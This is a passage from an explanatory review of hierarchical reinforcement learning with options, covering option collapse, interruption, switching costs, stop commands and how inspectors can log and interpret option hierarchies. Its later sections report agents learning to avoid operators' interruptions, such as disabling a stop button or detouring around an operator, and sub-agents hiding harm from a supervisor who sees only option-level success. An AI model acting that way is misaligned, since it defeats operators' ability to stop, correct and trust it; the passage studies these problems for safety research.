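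In another test, a simulated arm had to push a block across a table covered with penalty areas. COInS scored −21.6, while several of the other agents learned never to touch the block, which scores −30. The block-pushing skill did not account for the penalty areas, so a higher-level policy had to steer around them. COInS therefore offers limited protection against side effects, because its skills are rewarded for controlling one object and are not penalized for disturbing others. The method also needs a ready-made division of the state into objects, considers interactions between only two objects at a time, and builds a single chain of skills.

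### When experience goes out of date

Even with separate networks and no side effects, changing an option can harm the policy that uses it. Suppose a robot's high-level policy sets a goal five metres to the east, and the untrained low-level policy stumbles only one metre in that direction. The agent records that the five-metre goal earned no reward. Later, the low-level policy learns to walk well, but training on the old record still makes the high-level policy less likely to choose that goal.

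HIRO deals with this by relabelling old records. It looks for the request under which the current low-level policy would be most likely to take the recorded actions. Suppose a record contains three actions, and the current policy would take each with probability 0.2 when asked for five metres and 0.7 when asked for one metre. The whole sequence then has probability 0.008 under the first request and 0.343 under the second, so the agent changes the request to one metre. The correction is only approximate, because a robot that now walks well might not repeat its old stumbles under any request. The shadow-agent experiments, in which Nachum and colleagues studied HIRO's exploration, don't show how much relabelling contributed to its success.

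Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy and colleagues published in 2019, makes a simpler change by replacing the requested state with the one the robot reached. The high-level policy then learns as if the low-level policy had reached the requested state, so the record stays useful as the low-level policy improves. The low-level policy also learns from a failed attempt to reach one state by treating it as a successful attempt to reach another. A high-level policy trained only on such records might request states that the robot can't reach, so HAC also tests some requests and penalises those that fail.

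HAC has trouble when the state contains many objects, because a goal that is a complete state then specifies far too much. Chuck and colleagues found the standard version unworkable in both of their environments. They then gave it hand-picked goals, such as the ball's velocity, but in Breakout it still did worse than a flat agent. They suspect this is because it is hard to work out which level deserves credit for a reward, but they didn't test this.

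Another solution is to train in stages. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common version in which the agent first practises its options while choosing among them at random, then learns the high-level policy. If the options stay fixed in the second stage, their old records remain correct. The agent can also learn the options from recorded data before it starts. Either way, it must settle on its options before it knows which ones the task will require.

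Learned initiation sets can also go out of date. If an option fails from some state early in training, the agent may stop trying it there, so the option gets no practice from that state and never improves. Klissarov and colleagues note that initiation sets can shrink throughout training in this way. Skill chaining counters this by using optimistic estimates.

### How the option-critic collapses

The option-critic doesn't train in stages, and its options can disappear as it learns. According to Klissarov and colleagues, researchers have seen either every option last a single step or one option run all the time.

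The first follows from how the agent learns when to stop. In each state, it compares the value of continuing with option o to the average value of the options that the high-level policy would choose:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

Training lowers the stopping probability where this difference is positive and raises it where the difference is negative. If the high-level policy always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest option value, so the difference is never positive and training can raise the stopping probability but never directly lower it. For example, if the running option has an estimated value of 10.0 and another has 10.2, the running option becomes more likely to stop, even if the gap is just an estimation error. As the estimates fluctuate, each option will sometimes look worse than another, and its stopping probability will rise again.

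Bacon and colleagues added a small constant to A(s,o), which later work interpreted as a deliberation cost. A constant of 0.5 brings the total in the example to +0.3, so the option tends to continue. The designer has to find a suitable value for each environment.

Klissarov and Precup suggest a "rich-get-richer" explanation for the second outcome. An option that happens to receive some early training works better than one that is still random, so the agent chooses it more often and trains it further. Updating all the options together should reduce this advantage, because the rarely chosen options also improve. But if they improve by becoming more like the most-used one, the agent may end up with several versions of the same option.

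Bacon and colleagues attribute the collapse to the more basic fact that primitive actions are enough to solve any task. The two explanations are compatible, because the task's reward gives the agent no lasting reason to keep several long options, and small differences early in training determine which ones remain.

### Keeping options different

A diversity term rewards the agent for keeping its options distinct. In a common version, a classifier predicts which option is running from the states it visits, and the option receives a bonus if the prediction is correct. With four equally common options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. If the classifier gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, the bonus might be ln(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28, while four identical options would receive no bonus.

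A diversity bonus discourages duplicate options, but it doesn't make options last longer or do anything useful. Four options that each move the agent to a different corner and keep it there would earn a high bonus. Covering all the possibilities also becomes harder when there are many objects. Chuck and colleagues left diversity methods out of their comparison because their version of Breakout has 104 objects.

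In *Factored State Abstraction for Option Learning*, Abdulhai (2021) argues that the option-critic learns similar, short-lived options because each one has to learn about the entire state. Her example is a maze with 16 states and four actions, in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, possible flat policies. With three options that each cover every state, the count rises to 12¹⁶, or nearly 200 million billion. If the options need to consider only eight, three and four states, it falls to 4⁸ + 4³ + 4⁴, or about 66,000. These counts exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because a learning agent doesn't try every policy, but they show why narrower options should be easier to learn.

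One method builds the network from several small modules, and each option learns which of them to use. On a simulated key-and-door task, the agent's average final reward over ten runs was 0.87, compared with 0.55 for the option-critic and 0.04 for a flat agent. Each option also took on a different part of the task. The method showed no clear advantage on a task with a two-jointed arm, where every part of the state mattered.

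Abdulhai also varied what the options shared. When all the options selected modules in the same way, they became too similar. Performance was lowest when each option had its own channel for passing information between modules, perhaps because the options no longer coordinated what the modules learned.

### Options that compete

In *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) removed the high-level policy and had the behaviours compete for control. They call these behaviours primitives, but each is a complete policy, not a primitive action.

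Each policy compresses the current state before it acts, and pays a cost L for the information it keeps. A policy that keeps more information gets a larger share of control:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{L_k}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

If two policies have penalties of 2 and 1 for using information, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. They split any reward in these proportions, so a reward of 10 is divided into 7.3 and 2.7. A policy therefore gains from using information only where it can earn enough reward to offset the penalty, which encourages the policies to specialise.

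One policy could still dominate in every situation, so the researchers added a penalty of the sum of α_k L_k, where L_k is the cost of policy k. If one policy has a cost of 3 and the other 0, the penalty is about 2.86, but if both have a cost of 1.5, it is 1.5. The penalty keeps several policies active, but too large a penalty would hinder specialisation by making the policies' shares equal in every situation.

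They tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to reach a randomly chosen goal in a maze. All the agents had learned to walk beforehand. The table shows how often they reached the goal, averaged over five training runs:

| Agent | 3 possible goals | 10 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic | 18% | 7% |
| MLSH, which trains the two levels in phases | 32% | 5% |
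| Explicit high-level policy | 21% | 11% |
| Competing policies | 68% | 40% |

The competing policies did more than three times as well as the agent with an explicit high-level policy, which is the most useful comparison. Goyal and colleagues argue that a single high-level policy is the weak point when the environment changes because it has to make good choices in every state.

Competition doesn't make the policies independent, however. If a third policy with a cost of 3 joined the two in the earlier example, the first policy's share would fall from 0.73 to 0.24, even though that policy hadn't changed. Competition addresses the problem of one option doing everything, but because the agent recalculates the shares at every step, it no longer commits to an option for several steps.

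Wayfarer, the 2026 Atari agent, avoids both kinds of collapse by giving each option its own reward and a fixed probability of stopping. Training therefore can't shorten the options to one step or make them all pursue the same goal. However, their length also can't adapt to the game, and all ten share a network and depend on features that change as the agent learns. Lintunen and Machado measured the benefit of the options as a whole and did not separate these effects. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general solution to the collapse of learned options as an open problem.

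## Interrupting an option before it ends

Under call-and-return, an agent follows its chosen option to the end even if a better one becomes available partway through. The agent can often detect this from its value estimates, because they cover the states that an option passes through. It could therefore compare its options at every step and interrupt the current one when another has a higher estimated value.

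### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected return if the values are exact. Let Q(s,o) be the value of carrying on with option o in state s, and V(s) the value of letting the high-level policy choose again there. Both assume that the agent runs every option to its end. The rule is to interrupt o whenever

$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

Suppose continuing the option is worth 6 and the high-level policy would pick the best alternative, worth 7.5. Interrupting then gains 1.5. If this happens in 40% of runs, five steps after the option starts, and γ is 0.9, the value of starting the option rises by at least 0.4 × 0.9⁵ × 1.5 ≈ 0.35.

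The proof begins with an agent that applies the rule only to its current option and then goes back to call-and-return. If the rule never applies during a run, nothing changes. Otherwise, the agent exchanges a lower value for a higher one, such as 6 for 7.5, so on average it does at least as well as it would without the rule. The same argument applies to each later option, so an agent that always follows the rule also does at least as well.

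Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that crosses an open plane containing seven landmarks. Each option heads straight for one landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. The best route under call-and-return takes 600 steps, because the agent has to reach each landmark before it can turn towards the next. With interruption, the agent uses values it has already computed to decide when to turn early, which shortens the route to 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425.

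The guarantee is weaker for learned values. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 1, continuing an option estimated at 6 may be worth 7, and switching to one estimated at 7.5 may be worth only 6.5, so switching would lose 0.5.

### Putting a price on switching

Frequent switching also takes more computation. An agent that compares 70 options at each of 1,000 steps makes 70,000 evaluations, while one that runs 50-step options to their end makes only 1,400. Early in learning, frequent switching also undoes the benefit of options for exploration, because an agent that keeps changing direction stays close to where it started.

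Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, make this tradeoff explicit by charging the agent a deliberation cost whenever an option ends. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(s,o) - \eta\, D(s,o) \,\big]$$

where Q is the expected reward, D is the expected discounted number of times that options will end, and η is the price of each ending. With a price of 2, the alternative worth 7.5 is worth only 5.5 after the charge, so the agent continues with the option worth 6.

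Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.9, that is 0.19η, compared with η for an option that always ends after one step.

In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments, options trained without the deliberation cost soon shrank to a single step, the collapse described in the previous section. Raising the cost made options last longer. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent trained with the cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it mainly at intersections, where it had a decision to make.

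The effect on scores depended on the size of the switching cost, η. With η = 0.02, and counting only the immediate cost of each switch, the score rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. With η = 0.03, the Hero score fell to 13,490, and the Breakout score was slightly lower than with no cost. Results were more erratic when the agent also took future switching costs into account. A3C, a flat agent, had scored higher than the η = 0.02 agent in three of the four games, although under a different test procedure. The experiments therefore show that a switching cost can keep options long, but they don't show that an agent with long options outperforms a flat one.

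The right penalty also depends on the size of the rewards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed penalty with one the agent learns for each state and option.

### Losses in execution and in training

An option's termination condition usually determines where the option's own task ends, and so what the option learns to do. It usually also determines when the high-level policy may choose again. Liu and Jing (2026) separate these two roles in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can keep the termination conditions it trained its options with and still let the high-level policy choose again at every step.

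They use this separation to distinguish two losses from call-and-return. The execution loss arises because the agent keeps following an option after it stops being the best one. The policy loss arises because the high-level policy has learned which options are best when run to the end, and different options may be better for an agent that can switch before an option ends.

One example is a grid with a corridor on either side of a large obstacle. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the high-level policy always has a choice of two subgoals, each five steps away. The left-hand route takes 12 steps, but there is a 50% chance that a random jump on the way takes the agent one square past its first subgoal. Under call-and-return, the agent then goes back to the subgoal and still needs 12 steps in total. If it can choose a new subgoal immediately after the jump, it carries on and needs only 10,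 which brings its average to 11.

A square at the entrance to the right-hand corridor sends the agent to the far end half the time. Under call-and-return, the jump saves no steps, because the agent's subgoal is halfway along the corridor and it has to walk back. It needs 14 steps either way. An agent that can choose again at every step can step off the square and back on until the jump works. It reaches the goal in eight steps on average: one to reach the square, two more to make the jump work, and five from the far end to the goal.

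| High-level policy trained for | Return under call-and-return | Return when choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1, the difference between −12 and −11, and the policy loss is 3, the difference between −11 and −8. So most of the gain comes from retraining the high-level policy. But the retrained policy is the worst choice for an agent that still runs each option to its end.

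Liu and Jing prove that the four returns come in this order, allowing for ties, if the hierarchy has two levels and the options stay fixed. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again from the top can lower the return. Suppose a top-level policy can call A or B, and A in turn can call a or a′. The agent is running a, and finishing it is worth 8 to the top level. If the top level chooses again, A would now call a′, which is better for A's own reward but worth only 3 to the top level. B is worth 4, so the top level picks B and gets 4 instead of 8, because it can't call a directly.

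Liu and Jing's compatibility condition rules this out by requiring either that the hierarchy has only two levels or that the top level can directly choose everything the levels below it can choose. Most deep hierarchies would violate this condition, since they are designed so that the top level doesn't have to make such detailed choices. An agent can still avoid the loss in the example by following Sutton and colleagues' rule and comparing the values before it switches, since 8 is more than 4.

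Choosing at every step from the beginning of training also causes problems. The agent keeps interrupting its options, so they seldom get to practise their tasks to the end. In one of Liu and Jing's methods, the agent therefore collects experience under call-and-return but learns high-level values for an agent that will choose at every step:

$$V(s,o) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{o'} V(s',o')$$

This is the value of following o for one step and then choosing again. They tested the method with the option-critic in four rooms, where moves sometimes slipped or teleported the agent to a random square. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of a random event was one in three:

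| Random events | Options | Call-and-return | Same policy, choosing at every step | Policy trained to choose at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleports | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleports | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes reduced the average in all 12 settings that Liu and Jing tried, though results varied a lot between the ten policies in each setting. They also changed only the execution of trained HAC agents, which pursue subgoals, and the success rate of an ant-like robot in an environment with random disturbances rose from 49% to 72%. On three other robot tasks, success rates rose by only two or three percentage points, which fits the idea that interruption matters most when events are unpredictable. In a simulated running task, retraining the agent to choose at every step increased the average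 reward by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, both small compared with the variation between runs.

### Stop commands from outside

So far, the agent has interrupted an option because another had a higher value under its own value function. A human operator may want to stop an option for reasons that the value function does not include. The interruption theorem does not guarantee an improvement in that case, since stopping may lower the agent's expected reward.

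Under call-and-return, the high-level policy can't respond to a stop command until the current option ends. If every option lasts 50 steps, a command that arrives at a random moment takes effect after about 25 steps on average. If half the options last 10 steps and half last 90, the average length is still 50, but the average wait is about 41 steps, because the command is much more likely to arrive during a long option. If a robot gets stuck while running an option for opening a door, the option may never end, in which case the command never takes effect.

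A time limit on each option caps the wait. In a multi-level hierarchy, the limit has to apply at the level that checks for the command, because one high-level option may call many shorter ones.

Checking at every step removes this delay. Liu and Jing's separation suggests a way to add this check without retraining the options, in which the command interrupts the running option but leaves its termination condition unchanged. The command also has to override the high-level policy. If it only gives that policy another choice, the policy may start the same option again.

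Sutton and colleagues describe a mass that has to move from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. Running both options to the end takes more than 200 steps. With interruption, the second option takes over while the mass is still moving, and the task takes 121 steps. However, interrupting an option can also leave the agent in a state that is hard to continue from.

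The same motion is a problem if an operator wants the mass to stop. Suppose the first option has brought it to a speed of 0.04 per step. If the agent then stops applying force, friction slows the mass by 17.5% per step, and it slides another 0.19 units before coming to rest. For a robot arm carrying a cup, cutting the power could be worse than finishing the movement. A designer can instead have the stop command start an option that brakes the mass or puts the cup down.

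| How the agent handles the command | Delay if options last 50 steps | State left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Checks between options | about 25 steps on average, up to 50 | one where the option normally ends |
| Checks at every step, then does nothing more | one step at most | any state that the option passes through |
| Checks at every step, then runs a stopping option | one step at most, plus the time needed to stop safely | the stopping option's end state, if it succeeds |

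The stopping option has to work from every state where a command might arrive, which is a much larger set than the end states of the other options. Testing it only from those end states would miss the situations where it matters most.

The agent may also need to resume an interrupted option later. Sutton and colleagues consider it natural to assume that an option whose choices depend only on the current state can start in any state where it might continue. Such an option can resume from the state where it was interrupted. An option that counts its own steps can't do this unless the agent saves the count.

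### What an agent learns from being stopped

An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that disables its red stop button because it expects more reward without interruptions. The announcement presents the research as a new approach to corrigibility, which means that an agent doesn't resist correction by its operators.

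Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, formally define the property that such an agent lacks. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the policy it eventually learns. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, a similar method, needs only a small change to acquire it.

Q-learning and Sarsa differ in how they value the next state. Suppose that going forward from a doorway is worth 10, but half the time an operator makes the robot turn back, which is worth 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so with γ = 0.9 a step into the doorway is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the action that follows, so the same step is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average. If a detour around the doorway is worth 7, the Sarsa robot learns to take it and so avoids the operator, while the Q-learning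 robot keeps using the doorway.

This protection doesn't automatically extend to an agent that learns about whole options. If an operator stops the robot partway across a lobby, the agent may record that point as the place where its "cross the lobby" option ends. This does little harm if the option can start again from there, because the best choice available at that point is at least as good as carrying on. Otherwise, the agent will undervalue the option. If crossing is worth 9 when the robot finishes and 3 when the operator stops it, and each happens half the time, the agent will learn a value of 6 instead of 9.

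Intra-option Q-learning, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, offers a way around this. After each step, the agent updates every option that would have taken the same action:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o) \,\big]$$

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

The update uses the option's own probability of stopping, β, so a stop command doesn't count as the end of the option. Sutton and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones whichever options the agent runs, provided the options are fixed, their policies are deterministic, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always stops the robot at the lobby door would break the last condition, because the robot would never reach the states beyond it.

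Harb and colleagues' agent, by contrast, learns from the rewards that actually follow its choices, much as Sarsa does, so it could learn to avoid places where it is often interrupted. A planner can have the same problem if its option models include interrupted runs. For example, if the model of "cross the lobby" includes runs that an operator cut short, the planner will predict interruptions there and may choose another route.

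## What a hierarchy of options shows an inspector

An operator who can interrupt an option still needs to know when to do it. A list of options might help, because it is shorter and easier to follow than a list of primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints mean little to a person, but "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor" makes sense, and a person who disagrees with the plan can correct it at that level. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret.

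*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had earlier proposed hierarchy as an approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising a system when people can judge only a small part of what it does. A top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and receives rewards for them at long intervals. It delegates each decision to a sub-agent and rewards the sub-agent for carrying it out. The sub-agents therefore get frequent feedback even if people seldom give any. In a 1,000-step episode with 50-step options, a person would have 20 decisions to judge.

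This proposal requires people only to judge results. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a more demanding version, in which people oversee every level of a hierarchy in real time. That would be hard without understanding what each level is doing.

The claim that options make an agent easier to understand depends on four premises:

- The boundaries between options are visible.
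- Each option has a label that describes what it does.
- The label stays true when the agent uses the option in new contexts.
- The behaviour of the whole agent follows from the behaviour of its parts.

### Finding the boundaries

If an agent has an explicit option library and uses call-and-return, the boundaries between its options are easy to find. The program has to select each option and detect when it ends, so a designer can record both moments.

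The boundaries are much harder to see from outside because, as with the taxi, an observer often can't tell which option is running. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with the same difficulty in inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The observer sees only states and actions, and some of those actions may have been part of a longer option.

When options are very short, even an inspector with full access to the program learns little from seeing where each one starts and ends. SHARSA and QSO choose a new option at every time step, so a log of their choices is as long as a log of primitive actions. Wayfarer's options last five steps on average. In Goyal and colleagues' ensemble, the policies share control at every step, so no single option is running.

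Longer options would make the log easier to read but might make the agent perform worse, as QSO did when it had to keep each option for longer.

### Where labels come from

Many learned options have no label. The agent stores each one as a number or a vector, and somebody has to watch the behaviour to name the option, even if the vectors form meaningful clusters, as QSO's do.

Options with designed subgoals come with a label that states what the designer wanted each option to achieve. Nica and colleagues used such options because their termination conditions and intents are easy to define, and assumed that the subgoals were known in advance. However, an option may not do what its label describes. The label also states only where the option should end, so "reach the cup" applies both to an arm that goes around a glass and to one that knocks it over.

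An observer can also name an option by watching what it does. According to *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), people infer goals complex enough to make the actions they see rational, rather than simply memorising the sequence. This is a sensible way to understand other people, but it can mislead an inspector. Suppose a robot's option stops beside a window in each of ten runs. An inspector might call it "go to the window" when it has learned to stop wherever the light is bright, because both descriptions fit every run.

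### Labels written as logical rules

Logic can make labels more precise. *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021) describes an agent that learns rules about its own subgoals. The agent uses inductive logic programming to search for rules that explain its successful attempts to reach a subgoal (the positive examples) and exclude its failed attempts (the negative examples).

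In one environment, a robot moves through 16 rooms, some of them behind locked doors. Each option takes it to a particular room. The agent learned rules that amount to the following:

- The robot can go from room X to room Y if a corridor connects them.
- It can also go from X to Y if there is a lock between them and it has a key of the same colour.
- If it reaches a room that contains a key, it then has that key.

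An inspector can check these rules without running the robot. The rules also made learning about 40% more sample-efficient than in a standard hierarchical agent and helped the robot learn new maps.

However, the rules describe only what each option requires and what it changes. A table of learned values determines which option the robot chooses, and other learned policies determine how it moves. A human expert supplied the vocabulary, including "connected" and "has key", so the rules can't refer to anything the expert left out.

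The rule about keys is also incomplete. The robot can hold only one key at a time, but the rule doesn't cover what happens to a key it already has. A plan to fetch a red key, then a green one, and then open the red lock could satisfy all three rules and still fail.

Xu and Fekri measured learning speed and performance on new maps. They assumed that readable rules make the agent interpretable, and did not test whether people could use the rules to predict its behaviour.

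### When labels go out of date

*Are We On The Same Page?* (2020), which is about robots that explain their plans to human teammates, notes that an agent can use an option in different scenarios as long as the option's intent stays consistent with the domain where the agent learned it. The more widely an agent reuses its options, the more often it will run them in situations nobody considered when naming them.

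In the game Private Eye, for example, three of AgentOWL's options mostly failed after the researchers moved the starting position. The goal names had not changed, so a log of only those names would have looked normal.

Training can also make a label wrong. If Grasp and Lift share a network, training Lift may change what Grasp does. If an agent keeps learning after an inspector has checked its labels, the labels may need checking again.

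An inspector can find some outdated labels by counting failures. If an option succeeds 95% of the time, three or more failures in ten independent calls will occur only about 1% of the time, so that result is good evidence that something has changed. But counting failures only tests the outcome that the label describes, so it would miss an arm that still reaches the cup but now knocks over a glass every time.

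### From the parts to the whole

Accurate labels aren't enough to predict what a plan will do. Meehan and colleagues' arm almost never completed "Reach, Grasp, Lift, Carry, Place" with separately trained options, even though the sequence reads like a complete plan for moving a cup. Combining options can also produce new behaviour. In the earlier fruit example, an agent that combined two options went through a door it would not have chosen under either option alone.

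Ringstrom and Schrater argue in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can predict the whole from the parts if it stores the right information about each part. Their options have no rewards. Instead, f_g(x,a) is the probability that action a in state x achieves the goal, and f_c(x,a) is the probability that it doesn't violate a constraint. The option maximises the probability κ of reaching the goal without a violation:

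$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x') \Big]$$

The first term covers success on this step, and the second covers success later. Suppose the best action can't achieve the goal immediately, has a 98% chance of respecting the constraints, and leads to a state with a 90% chance of eventual success. Then κ is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882.

The agent also records where and when each option is likely to succeed or fail. It can combine these records for a sequence of options, much as a planner combines ordinary option models. An inspector can therefore read the probability that a long plan will fail in the same way as for a single option.

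Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximising reward conflicts with interpretability. Two options can have the same value even though only one of them ever violates a constraint, and an inspector who sees only the values cannot tell them apart. Suppose that success is worth 10 and violating a constraint is worth −10. An option that succeeds 60% of the time and never violates a constraint has a value of 6. An option that succeeds 80% of the time and violates a constraint the other 20% also has a value of 8 − 2 = 6.

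This is a good reason to record events as well as values. But the theory assumes discrete states and an agent that already knows how its actions change them. The record also contains events only if somebody has defined them as goals or constraints. If nobody defined a constraint about the glass, the arm can knock it over without affecting the predicted probability of failure.

A readable plan can also hide harm inside an option. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns in a footnote that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve people's goals. Suppose a cleaning robot rewards a sub-agent for removing visible dirt, and the sub-agent sweeps it under a rug. A supervisor who sees only that "clean the floor" succeeded will approve the decision. The supervisor has fewer decisions to check because the log leaves out what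 happens inside each option. Klissarov and colleagues make a similar point about software, where extra abstractions can clarify the overall structure while obscuring important details.

### Tests with people

Few studies have tested whether explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people, and such tests seem to be rarer still for explanations based on learned options. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 238 papers on explaining these agents, of which only 55 included a user study. Across explainable AI more broadly, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 237 papers that claimed some form of human explainability and found that only a little over half had tested the claim with people.

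Many of those tests only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or compared an explanation with an obviously worse one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure people's opinions, not whether an explanation works. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as find faults in an agent's behaviour.

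*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) describes such a test with 105 people. Participants prepared meals in a simulated restaurant kitchen, most of them with advice from a planner. Some saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Others also saw the subgoal, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal". A third group saw a list of every meal that needed chopped tomato. For some participants in each group, the researchers made about 15% of the advice bad by replacing the right action with one for a later meal.

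Among participants who received some bad advice, all three groups followed the good advice about equally often. Those who saw the subgoal were better at avoiding the bad advice, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. The subgoal may have exposed the mistakes by showing that the advised action was for the wrong meal. The longer list of possible purposes did not help in the same way.

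This suggests that a specific, correct label helps people notice errors. It is weaker evidence about learned options, because the researchers defined the subgoals themselves. The study also had only 15 people in each condition and didn't set out to test wrong labels, which might make people accept advice they should reject.

*ReShap* (2026) describes a test that researchers could adapt for options. Participants see a state and an interpretable version of the policy, then predict the agent's action. In the adapted test, they could predict where an option will end and what it will change before then.

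### Options inside a sequence model

Some agents have no explicit options. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for similar structure inside autoregressive models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as most language models do.

Small models learned to predict the next action and observation in recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goals. In one environment, the agent moved around a grid, and in the other, it controlled the joints of a four-legged robot called the "ant".

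The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the agent's current subgoal. In the grid, their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle. With four possible subgoals, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

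A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tried to change the behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a controller, a matrix U that adjusts the activity e halfway through the model:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

Switching the controllers on in the right order let the model complete longer tasks with subgoals in new orders. The model had a high success rate and needed no retraining.

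So far, the researchers had supplied the subgoals. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find them without labels. It represents each controller by a code of eight numbers and uses a gate β to decide when to replace it:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Here z_t is the current code and z̃_t is a proposed new one. If β is 0.02, the code stays 98% the same, and if β is 0.98, the new code almost completely replaces the old one. The gate therefore works much like an option's termination condition.

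The metacontroller was trained to help the model predict the recorded actions more accurately, with a penalty for putting too much information into the codes. During training, it could see the entire recording, including later events. The gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to about 1 when the agent's subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the resulting division of the recordings as essentially perfect, although training did not directly penalise frequent switching.

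This worked only when the original model stayed fixed. When it was trained together with the metacontroller, the gate usually switched once at the beginning and never again. What the model had learned already contained the boundaries, but further training could remove them.

The codes also made exploration easier. In the test tasks, the agent received a reward only after visiting every square in the right order. The original model did this about once in a million attempts. An agent that chose a new code whenever the gate opened learned to succeed often. None of the alternatives, including ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions, learned to do so within a million episodes.

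The evidence for labels is much weaker than the evidence for boundaries. The researchers ran the ant with random codes and named each code after the square the ant reached. They then switched on the "go to blue" code partway through new runs, which raised the success rate from 23% to 36%. In a test with two squares in an order the ant had never followed during training, the right code raised success from 10% to 24%.

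The codes clearly influenced the ant, but an inspector who read "go to blue" as a prediction would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. The test was hard because the codes came from other layouts and the ant sometimes had to turn back, which it rarely did in the recordings.

### Inspecting agents without explicit options

These results suggest that an agent without an option library doesn't necessarily choose each action separately. A model that outputs one action at a time can still represent a goal that lasts for many steps, so an inspector should look for one. Probes can help if the inspector already has a list of possible subgoals, but they can't identify one that isn't on it. A metacontroller doesn't need the list, but somebody has to interpret its codes afterwards.

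Changing a goal at a place where an inspector can read it may not change the agent's behaviour. In Kobayashi and colleagues' models, probes worked well from the middle layers almost to the output, while controllers worked best near the middle. To learn whether a goal drives the agent's actions, an inspector has to change the goal and see how the actions change.

Kobayashi and colleagues used unusually favourable environments, because they built every task from a few distinct subgoals. Ordinary tasks may not divide so neatly. They warn that their setup was highly controlled, and they leave tests on large language models to future work.

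### What to log for each option call

An inspector needs more than a list of option names. The records below would expose many of the failures described above, although no study has tested them as a set.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Option name or code, version of its weights, and source of its label | whether the option has changed since someone checked the label | whether the label is correct |
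| Starting state, and how close it is to states from training | use in unfamiliar situations | whether the option will fail there |
| Other available options and their estimated values | how close the choice was | whether the values are correct, or which events they combine |
| Duration and reason for ending: termination condition, interruption, time limit or stop command | options that get stuck, switch too often or seldom finish | whether the option stopped in a safe state |
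| End state, and how close it is to the next option's training states | bad hand-offs | differences that the agent's sensors miss |
| Whether the option met its subgoal, its success rate and number of attempts | unreliable options and some outdated labels | how the option reached its subgoal |
| Changes to other parts of the state, and any constraint violations | known kinds of side effect | harm that nobody thought to measure |
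| Every state and primitive action during the call | what happened inside the option | what the agent would have done in another situation |

Some agents already record part of this information. Xu and Fekri's agent tracks each subtask's success rate and number of attempts, and treats a subtask as reliable once it succeeds more than 90% of the time. For an agent without explicit options, the log could contain the metacontroller's codes and gate values, or a probe's output and measured accuracy.

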